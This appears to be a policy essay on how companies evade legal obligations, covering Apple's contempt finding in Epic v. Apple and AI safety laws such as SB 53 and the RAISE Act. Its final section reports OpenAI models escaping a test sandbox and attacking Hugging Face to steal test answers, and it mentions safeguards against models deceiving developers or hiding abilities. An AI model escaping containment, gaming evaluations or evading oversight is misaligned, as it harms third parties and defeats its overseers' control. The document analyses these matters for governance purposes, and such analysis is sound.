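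Apple said that it had adopted the restrictions to protect users' privacy and security, but the judge concluded that this explanation was a pretext, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that finding. The concern is reasonable in principle, since a link to an unfamiliar website can lead to fraud, and a link that logs someone in automatically has to carry information about that person. But Apple allowed developers to use such links for other purposes, and one of its own witnesses could think of no reason for the plain-text button except to stifle competition.

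The Ninth Circuit held that the plain-text rule and the templates violated the literal words of the injunction, which covered buttons and "other calls to action" as well as links. It assumed for the sake of argument that the remaining restrictions did not, but still found Apple in contempt over them because Apple had designed them to defeat the order. Whether a court may find contempt on that basis is now a question for the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit also sent the ban on video and news developers back to the trial judge to reconsider, because she had not found that it violated the injunction by itself.

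### What Apple told the court

On 16 January 2024, the day before the injunction took effect, Apple filed a notice telling the court how it had complied. In March, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction, and a six-day hearing followed in May. Smith recounts that during the hearing the judge came to suspect Apple was withholding information about its decision and presenting reasons it had prepared for the litigation. The judge then ordered Apple to produce all its documents about the decision.

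Apple claimed that many of its documents were confidential legal communications, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. A second hearing took place in February 2025. On 30 April 2025, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect, the judge held Apple in civil contempt.

Apple cited a report by Analysis Group, a consulting firm, as the basis for its commission. The report is dated January 2024, but the documents suggest that Apple had settled on the rate in July 2023. The judge found that the report had not materially affected the decision and called Apple's reliance on it "a sham".

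Apple answered that it had hired the consultants in spring 2023 to explore how to charge developers fairly for what it provides. That would have been before Apple chose the rate, so the consultants' early work could conceivably have influenced the choice. But the Ninth Circuit only had to decide whether the judge's finding was clearly wrong, and given the dates, it held that the finding was not.

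The judge also found that Apple had hidden its decision-making from the court. Apple called its January 2024 notice transparent and argued that it owed the court no further details because Epic had not asked for documents before the first hearing. Smith replied that this did not address the finding that Apple had tried to mislead the court, both in the notice and at the hearing, by giving reasons that were not its real ones. The judge wrote in the order, which Apple reprinted with its petition, that Apple's vice-president of finance "outright lied under oath". The judge asked federal prosecutors to investigate whether criminal contempt proceedings were appropriate.

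According to the same order, Philip Schiller, a senior Apple executive, had argued for complying with the injunction, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. An outsider who knew only Apple's financial incentives might have predicted the result, but a different chief executive could plausibly have decided the other way.

Apple objected that the judge had punished it for choosing the option that was best for its business and shareholders. This complaint is reasonable if all the options were lawful, since companies are free to choose the cheapest lawful way to comply. The Ninth Circuit answered that Apple's choice was not lawful. The trial judge said Apple had built a programme that "nullified the revenue impact of the Injunction".

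These findings come from a judge who was plainly angry with Apple, and the appeals court reviewed them with deference. But they rest heavily on documents Apple's own staff wrote at the time, and civil contempt requires clear and convincing evidence. The record is unusually good evidence of how one company approached an order, though much weaker evidence of how often companies behave this way, because few cases reach the point where a judge orders a company to produce its files.

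### Apple's defence of the commission

Apple's best argument for the commission is that the injunction required it to remove the anti-steering rule, which it did, and that the commission is a charge for using its technology. When a Fortnite player buys a character costume on Epic's website, the costume still appears on an iPhone screen, runs on Apple's chips and belongs to a game that Epic built with Apple's tools. The trial judge had accepted in 2021 that Apple was entitled to charge for its intellectual property. Apple argues that Epic should have asked the court to amend the injunction if it thought the new fee was too high.

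The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this. It acknowledged that the injunction does not mention commissions and held that Apple may charge one, as long as it is not high enough to effectively prohibit links. It also reversed the trial judge's permanent ban on any commission, which it considered a punishment rather than a way to secure compliance. The judge must now determine a permissible fee that covers Apple's necessary costs and includes some payment for the intellectual property involved. Smith recommended that Apple charge nothing until the court approves a fee.

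But the 27% fee was probably not simply the price of Apple's technology. Apple calculated it by subtracting three percentage points from its existing commission, and the judge had found in 2021 that Apple had never tied that commission to the value of its intellectual property. The new fee also left Apple with roughly the same income whichever way the customer paid. On a $10 sale, Apple would collect $3.00 in the app and pay for processing, or collect $2.70 through a link and pay nothing for processing.

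On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether courts can hold a party in contempt for conduct that an injunction does not mention. The docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists the hearing for 11 January 2027. In August 2026, Justice Elena Kagan refused Apple's request to pause the trial court's proceedings in the meantime. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports Epic's view that Apple's proposed standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". In terms of the formula, each new evasion would start another period T, and the company would keep the gains from each.

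### Whether it paid

The contempt order took effect immediately, so Apple's programme ran for about 15 and a half months. The gain per month isn't public, but it was probably large. Gadget Hacks reports Epic's claim that Apple's contempt delayed competition by more than two years and earned Apple billions. That period is longer than the programme ran, and Epic has an interest in a large figure. But the judge's order, in the appendix to Apple's petition, also describes the revenue stream Apple was trying to keep as worth billions. If so, keeping it for even a year was worth a great deal to Apple.

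The penalty is harder to estimate. The six contempt sanctions that the Ninth Circuit reviewed restricted Apple's future conduct, and none required it to repay what it had already earned. Smith doubted that any sanction could compensate Epic, because nobody can know how many developers would have added links, or how many customers would have used them, if Apple had let the market develop.

Evasion still had a financial cost for Apple. If it had introduced ordinary links with a modest commission in January 2024, it could probably have kept charging that commission, but the contempt order barred it from charging anything. Suppose, for illustration, that evasion earned Apple $100 million a month more than compliance would have, and that a modest commission would have brought in $30 million a month. Over 15.5 months, Apple would have gained $1.55 billion. It would then have to go without the commission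 for more than four years before evasion became a net loss. With a smaller gain or a more valuable commission, that point would come sooner.

The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether Apple benefited overall. But it does suggest that a company could reasonably have expected to benefit, especially if it thought a court might accept its reading of the injunction.

### The European decision

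The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about Apple's anti-steering rules in Europe a week before the contempt order. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let businesses, "free of charge", promote outside offers to their customers and make sales to them. This duty has applied to Apple since 7 March 2024.

In preliminary findings that June, the Commission said that Apple's terms did not let developers steer customers freely. Apple did not let developers show in their apps the prices available elsewhere, and it restricted how they used links. The Commission accepted that Apple could charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but it considered Apple's fees too high for that service. For example, Apple charged a fee on every digital purchase that a user made within seven days of following a link. Its American commission also applied for seven days.

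On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and ordered it to remove the restrictions. The Commission concluded that Apple had not shown they were necessary and proportionate. Apple responded that the Commission was treating it unfairly, harming users' privacy and security, and making it give away its technology. It also complained that it had spent hundreds of thousands of engineering hours complying with the Act while the Commission kept changing its demands. Apple introduced new European terms in June 2025, again with several fees, and challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in July.

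The European rule addressed price directly with the words "free of charge", but Apple and the Commission disagreed over which charges those words ruled out. The Commission took more than 13 months to reach a decision, only slightly less than the American court took with an injunction that did not mention price. Even if Apple had known from the start that it would be fined €500 million, evasion would have been profitable if it brought in more than about €37 million a month over that period.

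### Four methods of minimal compliance

Apple's methods do not depend on anything peculiar to app stores, and a frontier developer could use versions of all of them:

- Price: Apple allowed links but charged enough to make them pointless. A frontier developer that must give outside evaluators access to its models could attach costs or contract terms that few evaluators would accept.
- Friction: Apple added steps that would make some buyers give up. An AI company could offer evaluators a slow connection, low usage limits and a week to finish.
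- Literal reading: the injunction named buttons and links but not commissions, so Apple treated commissions as permitted. If a safety duty applies only when a company releases a model, the company may decide that it can skip the duty for powerful models it uses internally.
- Withheld information: the judge needed two hearings and Apple's internal documents to establish why it had chosen its terms. A regulator that sees only an AI company's finished safety report could take at least as long to discover that the company chose its tests because the model would pass them.

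## Wording an obligation so that its purpose binds

A longer injunction could have capped Apple's fee, banned its warning screen and specified what a button looks like. Apple could then have looked for a tactic the judge had not thought of, such as making the links slow to load. A shorter injunction telling Apple to "let customers choose freely" would have covered all of these tactics, but Apple could have argued for years about what "freely" meant, and a court might have refused to punish it for guessing wrong. Anyone who drafts an obligation for a reluctant company has to choose between these risks or combine the two kinds of wording.

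### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which are precise (a speed limit of 55 miles an hour), from standards, which are broad (a ban on driving at an "excessive speed"). Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) separates the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires after someone has acted.

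Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write but standards cost more to apply. Under a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, for example, every driver, lawyer and judge has to work out what "excessive" means. A rule is therefore cheaper overall only if it is applied often enough to recover the extra cost of writing it. Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $100,000 per model in legal advice and argument. It would recover the extra cost after 20 models. The few frontier developers might take a year to produce that many, and by then the tests in the rule could be out of date.

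This calculation leaves out evasion, which is another reason to be wary of rules. John Braithwaite's *Rules and Principles* (2002) argues that rules give more certainty than broad principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. Braithwaite expects principles to give more certainty when the conduct is complex and changing and involves large economic interests, all of which is true of frontier AI. He expects this especially if the principle is binding and more specific rules serve as guidance on how to meet it.

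Some evidence suggests that precise rules can be less predictable than they look. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, with those in the United States, which had several hundred specific ones. The Australian inspectors were more consistent with one another, because American inspectors could not check hundreds of requirements on one visit and ended up checking different ones. But nursing homes rarely have the legal resources of a company like Apple, or as much revenue to protect, and a broad standard may work less well against a company that contests every finding.

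### What American courts require

US law pushes judges to write injunctions as rules. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to state an injunction's terms "specifically" and to describe the forbidden or required acts "in reasonable detail", without referring the reader to another document. A company held in contempt faces sanctions and public disgrace, so it should be able to learn from the order itself what it must not do.

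The Supreme Court limited how far companies can exploit gaps in an order's wording in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949). A court had ordered a paper company to obey federal wage law, and the company then adopted several schemes that broke the law, including a fictitious way of calculating pay. An appeals court refused to find contempt because neither the law nor the injunction mentioned those practices. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that otherwise the company could invent a new scheme each time a judge banned one and claim immunity again. A company unsure what the order covered could ask the judge to clarify it, but if it took a calculated risk instead, it had to bear the consequences.

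*Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case, set out the modern test for civil contempt. A court may hold someone in contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred what they did. The test is mostly objective, so an unreasonable belief that one was obeying is usually no defence. The Court also repeated that people must receive "explicit notice" of what an order forbids and acknowledged that bad faith can justify sanctions. Apple and Epic both rely on this decision.

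The Ninth Circuit had gone further in a 2014 case about Sea Shepherd, an anti-whaling group. The court had ordered the group to keep away from Japanese whaling ships, but the group passed its ships and money to foreign affiliates that continued the campaign. The court found the group in contempt and stated that a party can breach an injunction by violating its "spirit", even if it obeys the strict letter.

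Smith relied on that case when the Ninth Circuit ruled against Apple in December 2025. On this view, a judge may look to an injunction's spirit when a company adopts a "dubiously literal" reading, particularly one designed to evade the order's goals. Rule 65(d) governs what an injunction must contain, but it does not require the judge to list every possible evasion or limit what a court may consult when interpreting the order. A company can sometimes escape contempt if its reading was reasonable and in good faith, but Smith concluded that Apple's was neither.

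Smith also argued from the injunction's wording. The injunction barred Apple from "prohibiting" links, and one dictionary definition of "prohibit" is to "severely hinder". Apple had in effect prohibited links by charging a commission so high that no rational developer would use one. Smith compared this to Maryland's early nineteenth-century attempt to tax the national bank, which the Supreme Court rejected because a power to tax the bank could be used to destroy it.

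The opinion does not settle which argument supports the finding on the commission. The court relies on the word "prohibit" when it discusses the commission, but says in a later footnote that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all" and that its spirit covers prohibitive ones. Apple and Epic each emphasise the passage that helps them.

### The question before the Supreme Court

In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed to hear only one of the two questions Apple raised: whether a court may find contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction does not address the conduct, or whether the injunction must clearly and unambiguously forbid "the precise conduct at issue".

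Apple's *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, filed in June 2026 to persuade the Court to take the case, argues for the stricter test. It says that the injunction stopped Apple from prohibiting specific things (buttons, links and other calls to action), and that Epic has stretched this into a ban on anything that makes steering unattractive. The order in *McComb* was different because it expressly covered every practice that violated the wage law. Apple also points out that the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge she could bar a prohibitive commission by modifying the injunction, which would be unnecessary if the injunction already barred one.

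Apple's best precedent concerns the US Department of the Interior, which paused offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A judge blocked the pause, and the department withdrew it and issued a new one. The judge held the department in contempt for circumventing the injunction, but the appeals court reversed in 2013 because the department had not violated the injunction "as drafted and reasonably interpreted". Apple argues that judges should deal with new conduct by changing the order for the future, without calling the company defiant. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports that Apple made the same objection to the "spirit" test in its main brief.

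Epic Games answered that Apple had violated the injunction's text, just as selling beer to minors would violate an injunction against selling them alcohol, even if it didn't mention beer. Apple could have asked the judge whether it could charge a commission designed to make links pointless, and Epic suggests that Apple didn't ask because it knew the answer. Epic also cites a 1972 case in which an appeals court held that a seller could not escape a ban on selling firecracker assembly kits by swapping components, leaving out the fuse or selling the kit in parts.

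The two companies also disagree about how other appeals courts would have decided the case. Apple cites a 2005 First Circuit decision that allows contempt only if the order forbade the precise conduct, while Epic cites several courts that have punished evasions an order did not mention. AEI, a Washington think tank, agrees with Apple that most appeals courts limit contempt to violations of an order's clear text.

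Epic's reading of "prohibit" seems reasonable for a commission that Apple's own analysis predicted would deter developers. It would be harder to apply to a 15% commission that deterred only some of them. Apple could then fairly have complained that the injunction didn't make clear where a permitted fee became a prohibited one. But if a court can only modify the order for the future, the company keeps what it gained from each evasion.

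The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, filed a brief in September 2026 that supports neither Apple nor Epic. The brief nevertheless rejects violation of an injunction's "spirit" as the standard for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). The government has interests on both sides because it enforces injunctions against companies, but judges also issue injunctions against federal departments, as they did over offshore drilling. The Supreme Court's docket shows that the government has asked to take part in the oral argument on 11 January 2027.

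Thirty-two states and Washington, D.C. support Epic. They argue that companies must not be able to evade court orders by slightly changing their business practices, and that a ruling for Apple could make it harder to protect consumers in other competition cases (IANS, *32 US states back Epic in Supreme Court fight*, 2026). The states bring such cases themselves, so they would have to draft and enforce orders under whatever test the Court adopts.

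### What each outcome would mean for drafters

If Apple wins outright, a company could try any method the order didn't name and risk little more than a new order. In the earlier formula, p would be close to zero for the first attempt. A general ban on "circumventing this order" might not help, because it doesn't identify any precise conduct.

A judge could still forbid an effect if the order made it measurable. For example, the injunction could have barred "any fee that leaves a developer with less from a $10 sale through a link than from a $10 sale in the app". In the earlier example, a developer kept $6.95 through a link and $7.00 in the app, so Apple's commission would have broken this rule by five cents. The judge would not have needed to predict that Apple would choose 27%, or even charge a percentage. But Apple could still have made the links hard to use without breaking the rule, unless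 the comparison also counted the buyers who gave up.

If Epic wins and the "spirit" test survives, an order's purpose will bind the company even when the judge has not written it down. Drafters should still state the purpose and word it carefully. The trial judge had found that Apple harmed customers by keeping them from making informed choices. Smith therefore warned that any new limit on Apple's fees must be tailored to that harm, and that a commission does not by itself change what customers know about their options. A purpose of "informing customers" would give a court less power over fees than "letting developers compete on price".

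The Court could also take a middle course, rejecting "spirit" as a separate ground for contempt but letting judges read an order's words in light of its purpose, which a 1924 precedent already allows. The choice of verb would then matter a great deal, because an order not to "prohibit, hinder or make uneconomic" would give the company clearer notice than one using only "prohibit".

The decision will directly govern only violations of court orders punished as contempt. Someone who breaks an AI safety statute usually faces a civil penalty, and the dispute would be about what the statute means and whether it gave the developer fair notice. The Supreme Court has enforced the fair notice requirement too. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), it set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of a change in its indecency policy. The contempt rules would matter once a court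 ordered a particular developer to comply.

### European anti-circumvention wording

When the European Commission orders a company to stop an infringement, it usually also forbids conduct with a similar "object or effect". The object is the conduct's aim, and the effect is its result. A company that reaches the same result by different means therefore breaks the original order. The Commission still has to show that the two results are equivalent, but it can do so from the effects alone, without proving what the managers intended.

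Such a phrase does little for an order whose main requirement is too weak. The Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft contained one. The decision also required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, but it let Microsoft keep selling the version with the player and set no price difference between them. Microsoft charged the same for both, and hardly anyone bought the version without the player. The order set no measurable outcome, such as a minimum discount, that Microsoft's approach could have failed to meet.

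Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act is a more detailed anti-circumvention clause. It requires the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") to comply "fully and effectively" with their main duties. They must not undermine compliance by any contractual, commercial or technical means, or through interface design. They must not make it "unduly difficult" for people to use their rights under the Act, for example by presenting choices in a way that isn't neutral. They also must not split up a service to stay below the size thresholds that bring a company under the Act.

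If the American injunction had contained wording like Article 13's, Apple would have found its warning screen and invisible button much harder to defend. Article 13 does less to settle disputes about price, because "unduly difficult" sets no numerical limit. It does not make enforcement fast either, as the Commission's slow decision on Apple's European terms showed.

Under Article 13, the Commission can respond to circumvention with more than a fine. It can open proceedings and specify the measures the gatekeeper must take, which turns a broad standard into a rule for one company. Article 8 also lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission whether its planned measures would be effective, although the Commission can decline to engage. As in *McComb*, asking is optional, and a company that expects an unwelcome answer has little reason to ask.

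### Redrafting a testing duty

Suppose an AI safety law contains this sentence: "A developer must test each model for dangerous capabilities before release."

A developer finishes training a model in January. Its engineers start using the model for their daily work in February, and in April it gives 40 business customers "early access". It tests the model in August and puts it on public sale in September. The developer can argue that it met a duty to test the model before release. But if the law's purpose was to discover dangers before the model could do damage, the duty failed for the six months in which the model was used untested.

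The obvious fix is to require testing "before anyone outside the company has access". This covers the 40 customers but not the engineers, who might run the model with access to important systems. Requiring tests "before any use" would cover the engineers, but it would also forbid the testing itself, so the law would need an exception for tests. The developer could then rename its early-access programme a "large-scale customer test". A broad standard, such as "before the model could cause serious harm", would avoid these problems, but the developer would say it believed the model was harmless, and nobody could show otherwise without testing it.

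A better draft combines a rule with a standard:

1. The purpose of this duty is for the developer to discover what severe harm a model could cause before the model is able to cause it.
2. The developer must finish its tests and record the results before it uses the model, or lets anyone else use it, for anything except building or testing it.
3. The tests must find any dangerous capability that a qualified outside team, with the same access to the model, can bring out within 30 days.
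4. Dangerous capabilities include, but are not limited to, giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems and evading human control. Use includes, but is not limited to, the developer's own daily work, previews for selected customers and trials in which customers use the model for their own business.
5. The developer must not do anything that has the object or effect of defeating the purpose in clause 1. For example, it must not test a weaker version of the model, or present a new model as an update to an old one to avoid testing it.
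6. Before it treats a use that involves any customer, or more than 50 of its staff, as "building or testing", the developer must ask the regulator and wait for an answer. The regulator must reply within 14 days and publish its reasons.

Clauses 2 and 4 close the loophole. Clause 2 no longer depends on the word "release", and the last example in clause 4 covers the renamed early-access programme. The examples also give the developer explicit notice, so a court could punish those forms of evasion even under Apple's proposed test. Because the lists are not exhaustive, a regulator can argue that something new belongs on them, though a court that required precise notice might not punish the first developer to try it.

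Clause 3 supplies the measurable outcome. Without it, a developer could satisfy clause 2 by spending an afternoon on easy questions. Under clause 3, the regulator need not argue about how many tests are enough, because it can commission an outside team and see whether the team finds something the developer missed. Even a careful developer will sometimes miss something, so it may be fairer to treat the first miss as a reason for further testing than as an automatic breach. The 30-day period is arbitrary, and a determined criminal could spend longer.

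Clause 5 is the most vulnerable to a ruling for Apple, because "defeating the purpose" does not identify precise conduct. The stated purpose is also limited to discovering harm, so a developer that found a dangerous capability and sold the model anyway would have complied. If lawmakers want the developer to withhold such a model, they need to impose a separate duty.

Clause 6 turns the option in *McComb* into an obligation. It is triggered by the number of staff and the presence of a customer, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. If it applied only "if the developer is unsure", the developer could say it had been sure. Whether the developer asked is also easy to prove, and the clause explicitly forbids failing to ask. So even if a court found clause 5 too vague, a developer that acted on a doubtful reading of "testing" without asking would still break a clear rule.

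The redraft would also slow down honest developers, because engineers often discover a model's faults by working with it, and clause 2 would make them wait to do so. A regulator with few technical staff might also approve a risky programme within its 14 days, and the developer could later cite the approval in its defence. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by allowing limited internal use after a shorter first round of tests, but they would then have to specify what that round must include and how limited the use must be.

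## AI safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

Under the redrafted testing duty, lawmakers decide what a developer must look for and when. California's 2025 law SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide nearly all of its content, including how much they promise to do.

### Voluntary pledges before the laws

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would test their models before release and protect the models' weights, among other things. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

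Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the White House pledges, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights carefully but did not say so publicly would have scored badly.

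Frameworks were common by late 2025 but not universal. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, names frameworks from five of the eight developers it covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public.

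### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous calendar year.

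A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. The topics include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control.

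The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In the report, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The imaginary developer that renamed its early-access programme a "large-scale customer test" could therefore argue that it did not have to publish a report.

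Internal use does not require a public report either. The developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights would not by itself count unless it led to death or bodily injury.

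The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The incentive to promise little

Suppose one developer writes in its framework that three outside teams will each test every new model for 20 days, and another writes that it will "conduct appropriate testing". If both give two teams ten days, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the public got the same protection from each. The second developer's vague wording has lowered p, its chance of a penalty in the earlier formula.

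SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a poor framework, whereas the European Commission can reject a poor antitrust commitment. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says of developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could weaken a limit on 1 June, release a model on 5 June that the old limit would have blocked, and publish the new framework and justification on 30 June. A court might hold that the old version still applied on 5 June, because the developer must comply with the framework it has published, but the statute does not clearly settle this.

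Developers have some reasons to promise more than the minimum. Their customers and staff may care about safety, and a company that published an empty framework would attract criticism. Most large developers had published fairly detailed frameworks before any law made them binding. But SB 53 makes detail riskier, so a company's lawyers now have a reason to remove it.

### New York and the European Union

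New York nearly enacted a tougher law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It drops the ban, copies most of SB 53, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

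The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second starting point, a company could delay the report by delaying its decision.

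The new office can also write regulations. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these could include further reporting and publication requirements. Such regulations could close gaps without another statute.

In the European Union, the law sets developers' basic duty. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public across the EU. Providers can show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. Those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means.

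The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. Signatories often have to do at least what the state of the art requires, so officials can measure a company against something other than its own document. If four developers run a certain test and the fifth doesn't, the fifth would need to explain why. But if all five neglect a risk, the state of the art may not require much.

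The company still makes the first judgement about its own risks. Under the Code, it must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether it considers the systemic risks acceptable. It must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation, which would make it easier to find out who approved a bad decision.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code's safety chapter |
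|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Who must follow it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign |
| What the framework must do | Describe the developer's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics | Be state of the art and keep systemic risks acceptable |
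| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not listed.

The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. From 2 August 2026, it was due to have powers to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There is therefore almost no record yet of how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art" or "acceptable".

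### GPT-5.3-Codex and triggers that developers judge for themselves

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out risk levels and the safeguards for each.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California's new AI safety law. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

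OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

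OpenAI also judged whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

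OpenAI handled uncertainty differently for the two triggers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company treated the model as High for cybersecurity even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, the company took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for its caution on the first trigger. But a framework that does not say what to do when tests are inconclusive lets the company decide case by case, and it will be most tempted to skip safeguards when they are expensive.

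OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. Outsiders cannot easily tell, which is a problem when a company writes the rules that bind it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly.

California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation appears to be public.

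A company can also decide that it has crossed a threshold before it has to. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from its current ones.

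This is evidence that developers don't always avoid setting off their own triggers. Counting expected speed-ups is also sensible if safeguards take months to prepare. But expectations are hard to check. A regulator could compare an observed speed-up with the company's records, whereas a less cautious developer with the same evidence could say it expected a smaller one.

### The Hugging Face attack

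In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Several AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target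 given only a general goal.

Even this fairly detailed threshold left important terms vague. The first test refers to flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought that the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that OpenAI could question whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. "Well-defended" and "new" are similarly open to argument. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said that it would publish a technical report after a review.

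In September, OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, according to Forlini. It released the model anyway. The release did not necessarily violate the framework, which allows work to continue once the company has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI also writes the standard for suitability.

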